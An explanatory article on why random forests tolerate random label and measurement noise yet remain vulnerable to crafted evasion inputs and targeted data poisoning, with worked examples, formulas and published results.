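# Random forests under random noise and under attack: why tolerance of one does not give resistance to the other

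## Random forests, random noise and crafted input

A random forest is a classifier made of many decision trees. Each tree votes for a class after a series of comparisons, such as whether a value in the input is above 0.6, and the forest returns the class with the most votes. Tin Kam Ho published the first such algorithm in 1995, and the version in general use goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman. People mostly use forests on rows of numbers, such as medical records, sensor readings or the properties of a suspicious file.

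In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) lists being "relatively robust to outliers and noise" among the method's merits. Noise here means random errors in labels or measured values that arise independently of how the classifier responds to them, such as when a thermometer reads a little high or a clerk ticks the wrong box. A crafted input, also called an adversarial example, is one that someone has deliberately changed so that the classifier gets it wrong.

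A forest that is accurate on ordinary data can still be easy to fool with crafted input. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) trained a forest of 80 trees to tell handwritten 2s from handwritten 6s, using images from MNIST, a standard collection of digits. Each image has 784 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1. The forest's error rate on 1,990 test images was 0.20 per cent, or about four images. They had tuned its settings on those same images, so this figure is slightly optimistic. They then took 100 images that all the models in their comparison classified correctly, and computed the smallest change to each that would flip the forest's answer. By two of their four measures of size, the changes were negligible. Of the seven kinds of model compared, the forest shared the lowest error rate, yet it and the other tree-based model,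 boosted trees, were the easiest to fool on every measure. They did not add random noise to the images, so the low error rate is only indirect evidence of noise tolerance, though it does show that the forest coped well with natural variation in handwriting.

### How a forest is grown and how it votes

A random forest is trained on examples whose classes are known. For each tree, the algorithm draws a bootstrap resample by picking examples at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set. Some examples appear several times in a resample and about a third do not appear at all, so each tree learns from somewhat different data.

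The tree begins as a single node that contains the whole resample. At each node, the algorithm picks a small random subset of the features (the measured quantities) and searches only these for the feature and threshold that best separate the classes. Inputs at or below the threshold go to one new node, the rest go to another, and the algorithm repeats the process in each. Breiman tried subsets of a single feature and subsets whose size grows with the logarithm of the number of features; with 60 features, the second rule gives six.

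The algorithm usually defines the best split as the one that lowers Gini impurity most, weighting each new node by the number of examples it receives. For a node in which the two classes have shares p and q, the impurity is 2pq, which is zero when only one class is present and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the classes are equally common.

Suppose a node holds ten readings from machine bearings, five sound and five faulty, with vibration and temperature each on a scale from 0 to 1. Its impurity is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. A split at temperature 0.5 might leave three sound and two faulty bearings on one side and two sound and three faulty on the other. Both sides then have an impurity of 0.48, which is hardly an improvement. A split at vibration 0.6 sends five sound bearings and one faulty one to the left, and four faulty ones to the right. The left side has an impurity of 2 × 5/6 × 1/6 = 0.28,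 the right side has none, and the weighted average is 0.17. The algorithm therefore splits on vibration. The one faulty bearing on the left happens to run hot, and a second split separates it from the others:

```
vibration ≤ 0.6?
├─ yes: temperature ≤ 0.7?
│        ├─ yes: sound    (5 readings)
│        └─ no:  faulty   (1 reading)
└─ no:  faulty            (4 readings)
```

The three end nodes are the leaves, and all inputs that reach a leaf get the same prediction. Breiman let his trees grow to full size without pruning them, so a single odd reading can end up with its own leaf, as here. If the label of that hot bearing was a clerical error, this tree has the error built into it. Many other trees in the forest will have grown without that reading and can outvote this one.

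Voting can make a forest much more accurate than its individual trees. On a set of sonar recordings, Breiman estimated an average error of 31.7 per cent for the individual trees and measured 15.9 per cent for the forest. On a set of printed letters with 26 classes, the figures were 19.8 and 3.5 per cent. He described how safely a forest gets an input right by its vote margin, which is the share of trees that vote for the right class minus the largest share that vote for any single wrong class. If there are two classes and 80 of 100 trees are right, the margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A negative margin means the forest is wrong. Breiman also proved an upper bound on a forest's error, which falls as the trees become more accurate and less correlated with each other.

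A tree uses a measured value only to compare it with thresholds, so in the tree above, vibrations of 0.10 and 0.59 have exactly the same effect, while 0.59 and 0.61 can lead to opposite answers. Schweimer and Scher (2022), in *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions*, explain that the thresholds of all the trees together divide the space of possible inputs into rectangular boxes. The forest's answer can change only when an input crosses from one box into another.

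### Four kinds of error

Errors can occur in a random forest's training data or in the inputs it receives after training, and in either place they may be random or deliberately chosen. The bearing example can illustrate these four cases.

| | Random errors | Chosen errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Training data** | Label noise or measurement noise: a tired technician writes down the wrong class for one bearing in ten, whichever bearings they happen to be. | Poisoning: a supplier relabels its own faulty bearings as sound, so that the forest will learn to pass them. |
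| **Inputs to the finished forest** | Input noise: the vibration sensor reads slightly high or slightly low. | Evasion: someone who knows the threshold damps a faulty bearing until it reads 0.59. |

*On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) proves that a random forest tolerates symmetric label noise, in which every label has the same chance of being flipped, as long as that chance is below one half and the training samples are large. *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2022) tests attacks that aim to lower accuracy in general. One forest's accuracy fell from 94.9 per cent to 77.5 per cent at the heaviest level of poisoning. These results are not a fair comparison of random and chosen errors, because the first is a theorem about large samples and the second is a measurement on a particular data set.

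### Average case and worst case

Robustness to noise and robustness to attack are different properties, and the difference is easiest to see in symbols. Let x be an input, f(x) the class the forest assigns to it, and δ a perturbation, meaning the changed input minus the original.

Noise robustness is a probability. For random δ with a stated distribution, it is

P( f(x + δ) = f(x) ),

the chance that the forest's answer survives the noise. Adversarial robustness is a statement about every perturbation up to some size ε:

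f(x + δ) = f(x) for all δ with size(δ) ≤ ε.

The first can take any value from 0 to 1, while the second is either true or false, and a single counterexample makes it false, however rare that counterexample would be under random noise. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, contrasts asking what proportion of nearby inputs are adversarial examples with asking whether there are any. Zhao writes about neural networks, but the definitions don't depend on the kind of classifier. The definition of an adversarial example varies between papers. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026), for instance, counts a perturbed input as adversarial when the classifier's answer differs from the true class, whereas Zhao compares that answer with the classifier's answer to the unperturbed input. The two definitions are equivalent when the classifier gets the unperturbed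 input right.

If the worst-case statement holds for ε, noise that never exceeds ε cannot change the answer, so the noise robustness is exactly 1. If the noise sometimes exceeds ε, the noise robustness is still at least the probability that it stays within ε. Noise robustness gives no comparable guarantee about the worst case, as a small invented forest can show.

Let nine sensors watch a machine, and let a forest have nine trees, each with one split on a sensor of its own. A tree votes "faulty" if its sensor reads above 0.60 and "sound" otherwise. (Real trees are deeper and share features, but this keeps the arithmetic exact.) The machine is sound, every sensor reads 0.52, and all nine trees vote correctly. Now let noise add to each reading an independent amount, spread evenly between −0.10 and +0.10. A tree changes its vote only when the error on its sensor is above 0.08, which has a probability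 of 0.02/0.20, or 10 per cent. The forest changes its answer only when at least five of the nine trees do so together:

P(at least 5 of 9) = Σ C(9, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(9−k), for k = 5 to 9, ≈ 0.0009.

C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k trees out of nine. The forest's noise robustness is 99.91 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for a single tree.

An attacker who can adjust the readings raises five of them by 0.081 each. Five trees now vote "faulty", the vote margin drops from 1 to 4/9 − 5/9 = −1/9, and the forest is wrong. Noise alone often moves a reading this far. If size is measured by the largest change to any one reading, the forest is not adversarially robust at ε = 0.10 on this input, and the attack works every time. Going from one tree to nine cuts the rate of random failures about a hundredfold, but the single tree and the forest both withstand a change of at most 0.08 to every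 reading at once. The vote's only effect on the attack is to raise the number of sensors the attacker must reach from one to five.

Measured values of noise robustness can be just as high. Schweimer and Scher trained a single tree on the Iris data, a classic set of flower measurements, and added normally distributed noise with a variance of 0.1 to each of the four measurements. Across 15 test flowers, the probability of an unchanged answer ranged from 0.567 to 0.99986, so noise robustness depends on the input as well as the classifier. Even for the flower at 0.99986, the noise has a 0.00014 probability of moving the input into a box with a different answer. Schweimer and Scher ran no attack, and the probability alone does not give the distance to such a box. If a single threshold accounts for the whole 0.00014, it lies about 3.6 standard deviations, or some 1.1 centimetres, away, which would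 hardly count as a small perturbation for a petal. In the invented forest, almost the same probability went with a change of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1.

It is just as unsafe to infer poor noise tolerance from a successful attack. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) argues that a nearby adversarial example may lie where natural errors almost never reach, in which case adversarial robustness is not a valid measure of how the classifier will behave in ordinary use. Zhao goes further and considers worst-case evaluation often unnecessary where nobody is attacking. That seems right for a weather station but is harder to accept for a fraud filter, where people can make money from a rare counterexample.

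Studies also use these terms inconsistently, so a reader has to check what each study tested. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) uses "robustness against noise" for a check of every possible input within 5 per cent of each test sample, which is adversarial robustness with ε = 0.05 by the definitions above.

### How large a change is

The worst-case definition needs a measure of the perturbation's size. Four measures are common, and each gives a different size for the perturbation δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0), which raises one feature, lowers another and leaves two unchanged.

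| Measure | What it counts | Size of (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | 2 |
| L1 | sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| L2 | straight-line length | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 0.4 |

A limit on L0 lets an attacker change a few features by any amount, while a limit on L-infinity lets him change every feature a little. The attack on the nine sensors is small in L-infinity (0.081) but not in L0, since it changes five of the nine features. Kantchelian and colleagues treat the measure as a model of the attacker's effort, and their method also accepts a version of L0 with a separate weight for each feature. They note that L1 gives the same result as L0 for features that are always 0 or 1, such as whether a file contains a certain command. L-infinity is useless for such features because any change has size 1.

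The size of the change a forest can withstand also depends heavily on the data. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) gives the average smallest L-infinity change that alters an ordinary forest's answer, computed with an exact solver. It was 0.332 for a forest trained on breast-cancer records and 0.009 for one trained on all ten MNIST digits. A claim such as "random forests are easy to fool" therefore can't be checked without a data set and a measure.

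### What the attacker knows, can change and wants

A size limit is one part of a threat model, a description of what an attacker knows, can change and wants. The standard vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), report AI 100-2 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It first divides attacks by the stage at which they take place, with poisoning during training and evasion during deployment.

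They then sort attackers by goal. Attackers who target availability want to make the system useless to everybody, for example by poisoning that lowers a forest's overall accuracy. Those who target integrity want to cause particular wrong answers, as in evasion. Those who target privacy want to extract the training data or the model itself, and their attacks have little to do with noise.

Attacks also differ in the attacker's capabilities. An attacker may control some of the training examples, their labels, the inputs at deployment, or the model or its source code, or may only be able to submit queries and see the replies. Finally, attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, which for a forest includes every tree and threshold. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit queries.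 Gray-box attacks lie in between, for example when the attacker knows which features the classifier uses but not the thresholds.

Kantchelian and colleagues deliberately worked in the white-box setting to learn how fragile the models themselves are, without any protection from secrecy. The evidence that secrecy protects a random forest in practice is poor. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) describes a black-box attack that uses only the classifier's decisions. Against a random forest with 81.76 per cent accuracy on a data set of forest cover types, the attack produced the wrong class the attacker had chosen in 96.89 per cent of attempts. Logistic regression, a single decision tree and several neural models were about equally vulnerable in the same comparison, so the weakness is not specific to random forests.

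Official texts also separate accidents from attacks. The EU's AI Act covers them in different paragraphs of an article on high-risk AI systems, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Paragraph 4 asks for systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" and mentions technical redundancy, such as backup plans, as one way to achieve this. Paragraph 5 covers unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. It names data poisoning and adversarial examples and calls, where appropriate, for measures to prevent, detect and respond to them, but does not mention redundancy. In the NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues separate accidents from attacks more sharply. They acknowledge that design flaws can make a system fail without an attacker, for instance through inaccuracy, but leave such failures out of their taxonomy.

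## Why random errors in the training data do little harm

A wrong label in the training data can make a poor split look better than a good one while a tree is growing, and it can give a leaf the wrong majority class. Symmetric label noise rarely does either when the nodes hold many examples and the probability of a flip, η, is below one half. When the leaves are small, individual trees do make errors, and the forest then depends on the vote across trees to cancel them.

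### Why the best split stays best

Take a node with a large number of bearings, of which a share p are truly faulty and a share q = 1 − p are sound. Noise relabels a fraction η of the faulty ones as sound and the same fraction of the sound ones as faulty. The share with the label "faulty" becomes

p(1 − η) + qη = p(1 − 2η) + η.

This pulls every share towards one half. With η = 0.2, a share of 1 becomes 0.8, a share of 0 becomes 0.2, and a share of 0.5 stays the same. A split depends only on the measurements, so the noise does not move any bearing to the other side of it, and the same formula applies to a node and both nodes below it.

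If p′ and q′ are the noisy shares, the Gini impurity becomes

2p′q′ = (1 − 2η)² × 2pq + 2η(1 − η).

The last term is the same for every node. The gain of a split is the impurity of the node minus the weighted average impurity of the two new nodes, so this constant cancels and leaves

noisy gain = (1 − 2η)² × true gain.

*On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* derives this result. It prints the constant as η − η², which is half the correct value, but this doesn't affect the result because the constant cancels. The factor is the same for all splits, so the split with the largest gain keeps the largest gain. At η = 0.2, the factor is 0.6² = 0.36.

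We can check this by scaling up the earlier example of ten bearings to ten thousand readings in the same proportions. The vibration split sends 60 per cent of them to the left, where five in six are sound. With a fifth of the labels flipped, the share labelled sound there drops from 0.83 to 0.7, and the impurity is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. On the right, where all are faulty, the share labelled faulty drops to 0.8 and the impurity is 0.32. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.32 = 0.38. The impurity before the split is still 0.5, so the gain is 0.12.

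| Split | Gain with true labels | Gain with 20% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| vibration ≤ 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.120 |
| temperature ≤ 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.007 |

Both gains shrink to 36 per cent of their former size, and vibration is still far ahead.

The same paper shows that noise also preserves the order of splits under misclassification impurity, the share of the smaller class, but can change it under entropy, −p log p − q log q. In its counterexample, 30 per cent of the examples in a node are positive. One split divides the node into equal halves with 10 and 50 per cent positives. A rival split sends 30 per cent of the examples to a side with only 1 per cent positives and the rest to a side with about 42 per cent. With true labels, the rival has the higher entropy gain, 0.169 bits to 0.147. With 40 per cent of the labels flipped, the equal halves have the higher gain, 0.0047 bits to 0.0042.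 This happens because entropy gives a large gain for a nearly pure node, and after so much noise no node is nearly pure. Under Gini, the equal halves have the higher gain in both cases. The paper suggests that the example may not be typical, since in a large number of simulations entropy led to the same split with and without noise.

### The majority in a leaf

A leaf predicts the class that most of its training examples belong to. Symmetric noise, which flips each label with probability η, shrinks the difference between the two classes' shares from p − q to (1 − 2η)(p − q). As long as η is below one half, the difference keeps its sign, so the majority class stays the same. For example, if 80 per cent of the examples in a leaf are labelled faulty, 20 per cent noise reduces that share to 68 per cent.

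If all the examples in a leaf truly belong to one class, the noise doesn't have to be symmetric. The error rate can then differ from example to example, and the majority label in a large leaf will still be right as long as every rate is below one half.

Since the splits and the leaf predictions are unchanged, noise can only affect when the tree stops growing. A limit on depth or a minimum number of examples per leaf does not depend on the labels, so with either rule and enough data, the noisy labels produce the same tree as the true ones. A forest of such trees then gives the same answers.

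### How many examples a node needs

The formulas above describe averages, but in a small leaf, random errors can still give the wrong class a majority. A leaf with a single example gets the wrong class with probability η. A leaf of five examples that truly belong to one class gets the wrong class only if at least three labels flip, which happens in 5.8 per cent of cases at η = 0.2. With 25 such examples, the figure is below 0.1 per cent.

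*On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* gives a general bound. Let d be the true difference between the class shares in a leaf. The majority stays right with a probability of at least 1 − δ if the number of examples n satisfies

n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / (d²(1 − 2η)²).

For a pure leaf and 99 per cent certainty, this bound requires 26 examples at η = 0.2 and 231 at η = 0.4. For a leaf with a 60–40 majority, it requires 640 even at η = 0.2. The bound is loose, as the exact figures for pure leaves show, but it gives a good idea of how the requirement grows. Going from 20 to 40 per cent noise multiplies the number of examples required by (0.6/0.2)² = 9. A similar condition applies to the choice between two splits, with d replaced by the difference between their gains.

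An experiment on simulated data, in which two classes occupy alternate squares of a two-by-two checkerboard, came close to this ratio. A single tree needed about 400 training examples to reach 95 per cent accuracy at 20 per cent noise, and about 4,000 at 40 per cent. Another run used 20,000 training examples and varied the minimum leaf size. Noise still harmed trees with very small leaves, but a minimum of 50 examples per leaf seemed to be enough at 30 per cent noise.

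The paper also reports tests of 100-tree forests on six real data sets, again with at least 50 examples in every leaf and correct labels in the test data. Results for two of these sets appear here, with those of a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that does not use trees, for comparison.

| Data set | Classifier | Accuracy, no noise | 20% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
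| Spam | Random forest | 91.8% | 91.5% | 88.7% |
| | Single tree | 89.0% | 87.4% | 79.6% |
| | SVM | 89.7% | 83.4% | 69.2% |
| Gene splicing | Random forest | 94.6% | 93.0% | 81.9% |
| | Single tree | 91.4% | 89.8% | 73.6% |
| | SVM | 90.9% | 86.1% | 67.2% |

With a fifth of the labels wrong, the forest lost 0.3 percentage points of accuracy on spam and 1.6 on gene splicing. The result on German credit records, one of the six, should not count as evidence of robustness. The forest's accuracy there stayed at about 69 per cent at every noise level, but 70 per cent of the records belong to one class, so always guessing that class would have done just as well.

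### What the vote adds

The forest did better than the single tree at every noise level in that table, although both had the same minimum leaf size. The reason is that averaging reduces variance, which here means how much a tree's output for a given input would change if we drew the training data, label errors included, all over again. If B trees each have variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, their average has variance

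ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B.

With 100 trees and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to 0.109σ², about a ninth of the variance of one tree. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 0.505σ², and adding trees cannot bring it below 0.5σ², because more trees shrink only the second term. A forest therefore picks a random subset of features at each node to reduce the correlation. Trees that search different features tend to split the data differently, so a wrong label that spoils one tree's answer may have no effect on another's.

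Breiman's upper bound on the error of a forest, mentioned earlier, expresses a similar idea:

error ≤ ρ̄(1 − s²)/s².

Here s, the strength of the trees, is the average vote margin over all inputs. With two classes, ρ̄ is the average correlation between two trees' successes and failures, so it is high when the trees tend to fail on the same inputs. The bound comes from Chebyshev's inequality, by which a margin with average s and variance v is negative with probability at most v/s². Breiman showed that the variance of the margin is at most ρ̄(1 − s²).

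The bound shows that strength and correlation matter, but it can be far above the actual error. In a simulation with ten classes and a thousand yes-or-no features, Breiman grew trees that were wrong about 60 per cent of the time. Their strength was 0.28 and their correlation 0.065, which puts the bound at 76 per cent, but the forest's measured error was 2.8 per cent. So very weak trees can form an accurate forest if they are wrong about different inputs. Random label errors make the trees weaker, but there is no particular reason to expect them to make the trees wrong about the same inputs.

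### Breiman's test with one wrong label in twenty

Breiman tested noise tolerance on nine small data sets, comparing random forests with AdaBoost, which builds its trees one after another and gives more weight each time to the training examples that the previous tree got wrong. He set aside a tenth of each data set for testing, changed 5 per cent of the remaining labels to another class at random, and measured how much the test error rose compared with training on the original labels. He repeated this 50 times for each set.

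AdaBoost's error rose by 43.2 per cent on breast-cancer records and by 48.9 per cent on the voting records of US congressmen. The forest's rose by 1.8 and 6.3 per cent. These increases are relative, so on the breast-cancer records AdaBoost's error would go from about 3.2 to about 4.6 per cent of cases. Over all nine sets, the average increase was 21 per cent for AdaBoost and 2 per cent for the forest. The forest did slightly worse than AdaBoost only on Ecoli, a set of bacterial proteins, where its error rose by 7.9 per cent against AdaBoost's 7.5. On sonar recordings the forest's error fell by 6.6 per cent, probably by chance, as each test used only about 21 recordings.

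According to Breiman, sensible trees keep disagreeing with a wrong label, so AdaBoost counts the example as misclassified, keeps raising its weight, and ends up concentrating on the mislabeled examples. A forest grows each tree without regard to the other trees' mistakes, so a wrong label never gains extra influence.

### Fully grown trees

The trees in Breiman's test were fully grown, with leaves far smaller than the theory of label noise requires, so a wrong label could get a leaf of its own. Wilton and Ye (2023), in *Robust Loss Functions for Training Decision Trees with Noisy Labels*, consider a tree that uses Gini impurity and keeps splitting until no split has a positive gain. They prove that it stops at a node only if every possible split would give both children the same class shares as the node. This almost never happens when labels are flipped at random in a finite sample.

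They measured the effect on six data sets, using forests of 100 trees whose leaves could contain as few as one example. Four of the sets are shown here, and those with more than two classes were reduced to two. The MNIST task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and the CIFAR-10 task was to tell animals from vehicles in small colour photographs.

| Data set | Single tree: 0%, 20%, 40% noise | Random forest: 0%, 20%, 40% noise |
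|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.1%, 74.6%, 57.7% | 98.2%, 97.7%, 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.4%, 64.9%, 55.3% | 85.7%, 84.5%, 75.1% |
| Forest cover types | 95.1%, 75.4%, 58.0% | 97.8%, 89.2%, 66.2% |
| Mushrooms | 100%, 77.9%, 59.1% | 100%, 86.0%, 62.9% |

A fully grown tree's error rate is close to the share of wrong labels in its training data. On the mushroom data, where the task is to tell edible species from poisonous ones, a tree that is perfectly accurate without noise makes 22 per cent errors with 20 per cent label noise and 41 per cent with 40 per cent. At 20 per cent noise, the forest's vote removes nearly all of the added errors on MNIST, but less than half on the mushroom data. A likely explanation is that the mushroom trees are more correlated, because a few well-chosen traits give them far fewer ways to differ than MNIST's 784 pixels do. Moderate noise does little harm on many data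 sets, but not on all of them.

Changing the splitting criterion can help. With the misclassification impurity, a tree stops splitting a node once the same class leads in the node and on both sides of every possible split, so it doesn't isolate a few stray labels. With this criterion the forest still reached 97.8 per cent accuracy on mushrooms at 40 per cent noise. But trees may stop too early when the labels are good: on forest cover types without noise, accuracy was 79.0 per cent instead of 97.8. Wilton and Ye propose a criterion with an adjustable setting, which they tune on part of the noisy training data. It reached 97.7 per cent on clean forest cover labels and 98.2 per cent on mushrooms at 40 per cent noise.

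### When one class gets more wrong labels

Real labelling errors are often lopsided. A technician may overlook many faults but seldom report one that isn't there. Suppose that a fraction α of the faulty bearings get the label "sound" and a fraction β of the sound ones get the label "faulty". The share with the label "faulty" is then

p(1 − α − β) + β.

For two classes and Gini impurity, the best split stays the best because noise shrinks the gain of every split by the same factor, (1 − α − β)². Noise can still change the majority label in a leaf. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, a leaf whose true share of faulty bearings is p predicts "faulty" only if 0.4p + 0.2 is above 0.5, so p must be above 75 per cent. A leaf in which 70 per cent are faulty gives the wrong answer, however many examples it holds.

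Leaves that truly contain one class are still safe at these rates, since 60 per cent of the labels remain correct in a leaf whose examples are all truly faulty. This may be why forests did so well in the simulations in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*, where the classes do not overlap. With error rates of 40 per cent in one class and 20 per cent in the other, the forests' accuracy stayed between 95.4 and 99.9 per cent on four simulated sets. The paper's theorems do not cover this result.

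In Wilton and Ye's experiments on six real data sets, forests were less accurate when one class had a higher rate of wrong labels than when both classes had the same rate. A forest trained on MNIST was 95.8 per cent accurate with 30 per cent of the labels wrong in both classes. With 20 per cent wrong in one class and 40 per cent in the other, it was 88.7 per cent accurate, although the total number of wrong labels was about the same. Someone who chooses which labels to flip can concentrate the errors much more narrowly than this.

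### Errors in the measurements

Random errors can also affect the measured values in the training data. *Small margin ensembles can be robust to class-label noise* (Sabzevari, Martínez-Muñoz and Suárez, 2015) cites earlier work reporting that such errors usually harm a classifier less than wrong labels do, unless most of the values are corrupt. This finding is about classifiers in general, but there is reason to expect the same of forests, because a small error affects a split only if it moves the value across the threshold.

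Noise in a feature, however, has no simple counterpart to the factor (1 − 2η)². It typically lowers the gain of splits on that feature but not on others, so the order of the splits can change. If the vibration sensor is noisy enough, the trees will split on temperature instead. That may be the right choice if the sensor will be just as noisy when the forest is in use, but it wastes information if someone is going to replace the sensor.

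### Smaller resamples

Growing each tree on fewer examples is a simple way to make a forest more tolerant of wrong labels. A standard resample leaves out only about a third of the examples, so a given wrong label appears in most of the trees. If the trees are fully grown, the forest then tends to predict the wrong label at that example's location and can also make errors close to it. With resamples smaller than about 69 per cent of the training set, each example appears in fewer than half of the trees. The trees grown without the wrong label can then outvote the others, because they rely on its correctly labelled neighbours.

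Sabzevari and colleagues tested this on 25 data sets with 500 fully grown trees per classifier. They started with bagging, a simpler method that also grows its trees on resamples but, unlike a random forest, searches all the features at every node. With 20 per cent label noise, resamples one fifth of the usual size made bagging significantly more accurate on 21 sets and less accurate on three.

The results for random forests were much less clear:

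| Label noise | Small resamples better | No significant difference | Small resamples worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 3 | 21 |
| 5% | 1 | 6 | 18 |
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 13 |
| 20% | 11 | 5 | 9 |

Sabzevari and colleagues attribute the difference to the random choice of features, which already makes the trees in a forest diverse. Smaller resamples therefore add less diversity, and they make each tree somewhat less accurate. They recommend keeping the standard size as a default and trying smaller resamples when many labels are likely to be wrong. At 20 per cent noise, no resample size they tried was significantly better than the others across all 25 sets.

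### Comparison with newer models

Random forests are no longer the most noise-tolerant models for tabular data. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table, such a model takes in the labelled rows along with the rows to classify, and predicts the missing labels without further training. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) report in *TabICLv2* that two of these models, their own TabICLv2 and the competing RealTabPFN-2.5, are quite robust to added label noise compared with tree-based models.

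That comparison is with tree-based models as a group, including boosted trees as well as forests. Breiman found that AdaBoost, an early form of boosting, was much more sensitive to wrong labels than forests were, so the new models may have a smaller advantage over random forests than over boosted trees. The advantage could come from training on millions of artificial tables. Qu and colleagues generate each table from a network of variables and leave some of these out, so the model trains on labels that the remaining columns don't fully determine.

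## Why chosen errors in the training data do more harm

The results on symmetric label noise depend on about the same share of labels being wrong in every part of the data. If a fifth of all labels are wrong, then about a fifth are wrong in each large leaf, and the correct labels keep their majority. A poisoner can instead put all the wrong labels in one part of the data, where even a small number can form a majority.

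### Sixteen labels in one leaf

Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples and one leaf of a tree holds 40 of them, 35 positive and 5 negative. For simplicity, assume the splits stay fixed, so that wrong labels can only change what the leaves predict. Random noise that flips 2 per cent of all labels changes 200 of them, but on average only 0.8 of those are in this leaf. The probability that the noise gives the leaf a negative majority is below one in 10^17.

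A poisoner flips 16 of the 35 positive labels. The leaf now holds 19 positive and 21 negative labels, so it predicts "negative". The poisoner changed 0.16 per cent of the training labels, less than a tenth of what the random noise changed. Random noise would have to flip about 46 per cent of all labels to flip 16 of these positives on average. At that rate it would also flip about two of the five negatives, so the leaf would still have a positive majority of about 21 to 19.

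Before the attack, the leaf misclassified 5 of its 40 examples, and now it misclassifies 35. If future inputs fall into the leaves in the same proportions, the tree's error rate rises by 30 in 10,000, or 0.3 percentage points. Likewise, in any other leaf where one class leads by D examples, the poisoner has to flip just over D/2 labels to add D errors. In a fixed tree with enough suitable leaves, flipping 10 per cent of the labels can therefore add almost 20 percentage points of error.

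Real attacks can change the splits as well. Symmetric noise leaves the order of the splits unchanged under Gini impurity, but a chosen flip can lower the gain of one split and raise that of another. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) gives an example of a node with eleven training examples, where the best split has an entropy gain of 0.16 bits. Flipping one positive label on the left side of the split lowers the gain to 0.05, while flipping the one negative label there raises it to 0.44. A single flip hardly matters at the root of a large tree, where thousands of examples determine the split, but it can easily change the splits further down.

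### The limit for malicious errors

Learning theory has a version of this contrast that applies to every learning algorithm. Angluin and Laird introduced a simple model of random label noise, which affects each example independently. *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* studies this kind of noise. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), many efficient algorithms can be modified to reach arbitrarily high accuracy under such noise at any noise rate a fixed distance below one half.

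Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, consider a much more powerful source of errors. Each time the learner asks for an example, there is a probability β that an adversary supplies it. The adversary can submit anything, with false features as well as a false label, and knows the true rule, the distribution of the data and the internal state of the learning algorithm. Kearns and Li prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε on each class unless

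β < ε/(1 + ε).

For a target error of 5 per cent, the limit on β, the adversary's share of the examples, is 0.05/1.05, or 4.76 per cent. If the adversary supplies 10 per cent of the examples, no algorithm can guarantee an error below 11.1 per cent. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* notes that the limit on β holds for any sample size, and proves that the number of examples needed grows without bound as β approaches that limit.

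The proof constructs two situations that produce identical training data. For bearings, suppose there are two rare types, A and B. One type is always faulty and the other always sound, but the learner has no prior information about which is which. The faulty type makes up 5 per cent of all faulty bearings, the sound type makes up 5 per cent of all sound ones, and the other bearings are easy to classify.

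Suppose type A is faulty and type B is sound. When the adversary gets to answer a request for a faulty bearing, it submits a B, and when it gets to answer a request for a sound one, it submits an A. With β at 4.76 per cent, honest examples make up 95.24 per cent of the bearings labelled "faulty", and 5 per cent of those are As. True As and false Bs therefore each make up 4.76 per cent of the bearings with that label. As and Bs are equally common under the label "sound" too, for the same reason. The data would look the same if B were the faulty type and the adversary swapped its answers. So whatever the learner decides about A and B, it gets at least 5 per cent of one class wrong in one of these two situations.

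Random noise at the same rate would leave about 95 per cent of the labels on type A correct, so a forest trained on a large sample would learn to classify type A correctly.

Chance decides which examples Kearns and Li's adversary can corrupt. A poisoner who can choose them needs even fewer. If both classes are equally common, flipping half of the labels on type A and half of those on type B changes only 2.5 per cent of all labels, and the two types again look the same. The learner may then be wrong about 5 per cent of all bearings, or two errors per flipped label, as in the leaf.

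These are worst-case limits, and a particular data set may be much harder to poison. Kearns and Li also show that if β is below ε/4, which is 1.25 per cent for a target error of 5 per cent, a rule that comes close to the fewest possible disagreements with the training labels will reach the target with high probability, given enough examples. However, finding such a rule may take an impractical amount of computation, and a random forest, which chooses its splits one at a time, doesn't search for one.

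Errors of this kind can also occur without an attacker. Kearns and Li mention equipment that malfunctions repeatedly for a short time and garbles many examples in a row. A technician who always misreads one type of bearing would have a similar effect. The guarantees from the theory of random label noise don't apply in such cases.

### How many poisoned examples a resample misses

A forest grows each tree on its own resample, so we might hope that most trees never see the poisoned examples. Let r of the n training examples be poisoned. A standard resample of n draws misses all of them with probability

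(1 − r/n)^n ≈ e^(−r).

The chance that a tree's bootstrap sample contains no poisoned examples is 37 per cent if the training data has one, 5 per cent if it has three and less than one in 20,000 if it has ten. So when an attack uses more than a few poisoned examples, nearly every tree is trained on at least one of them.

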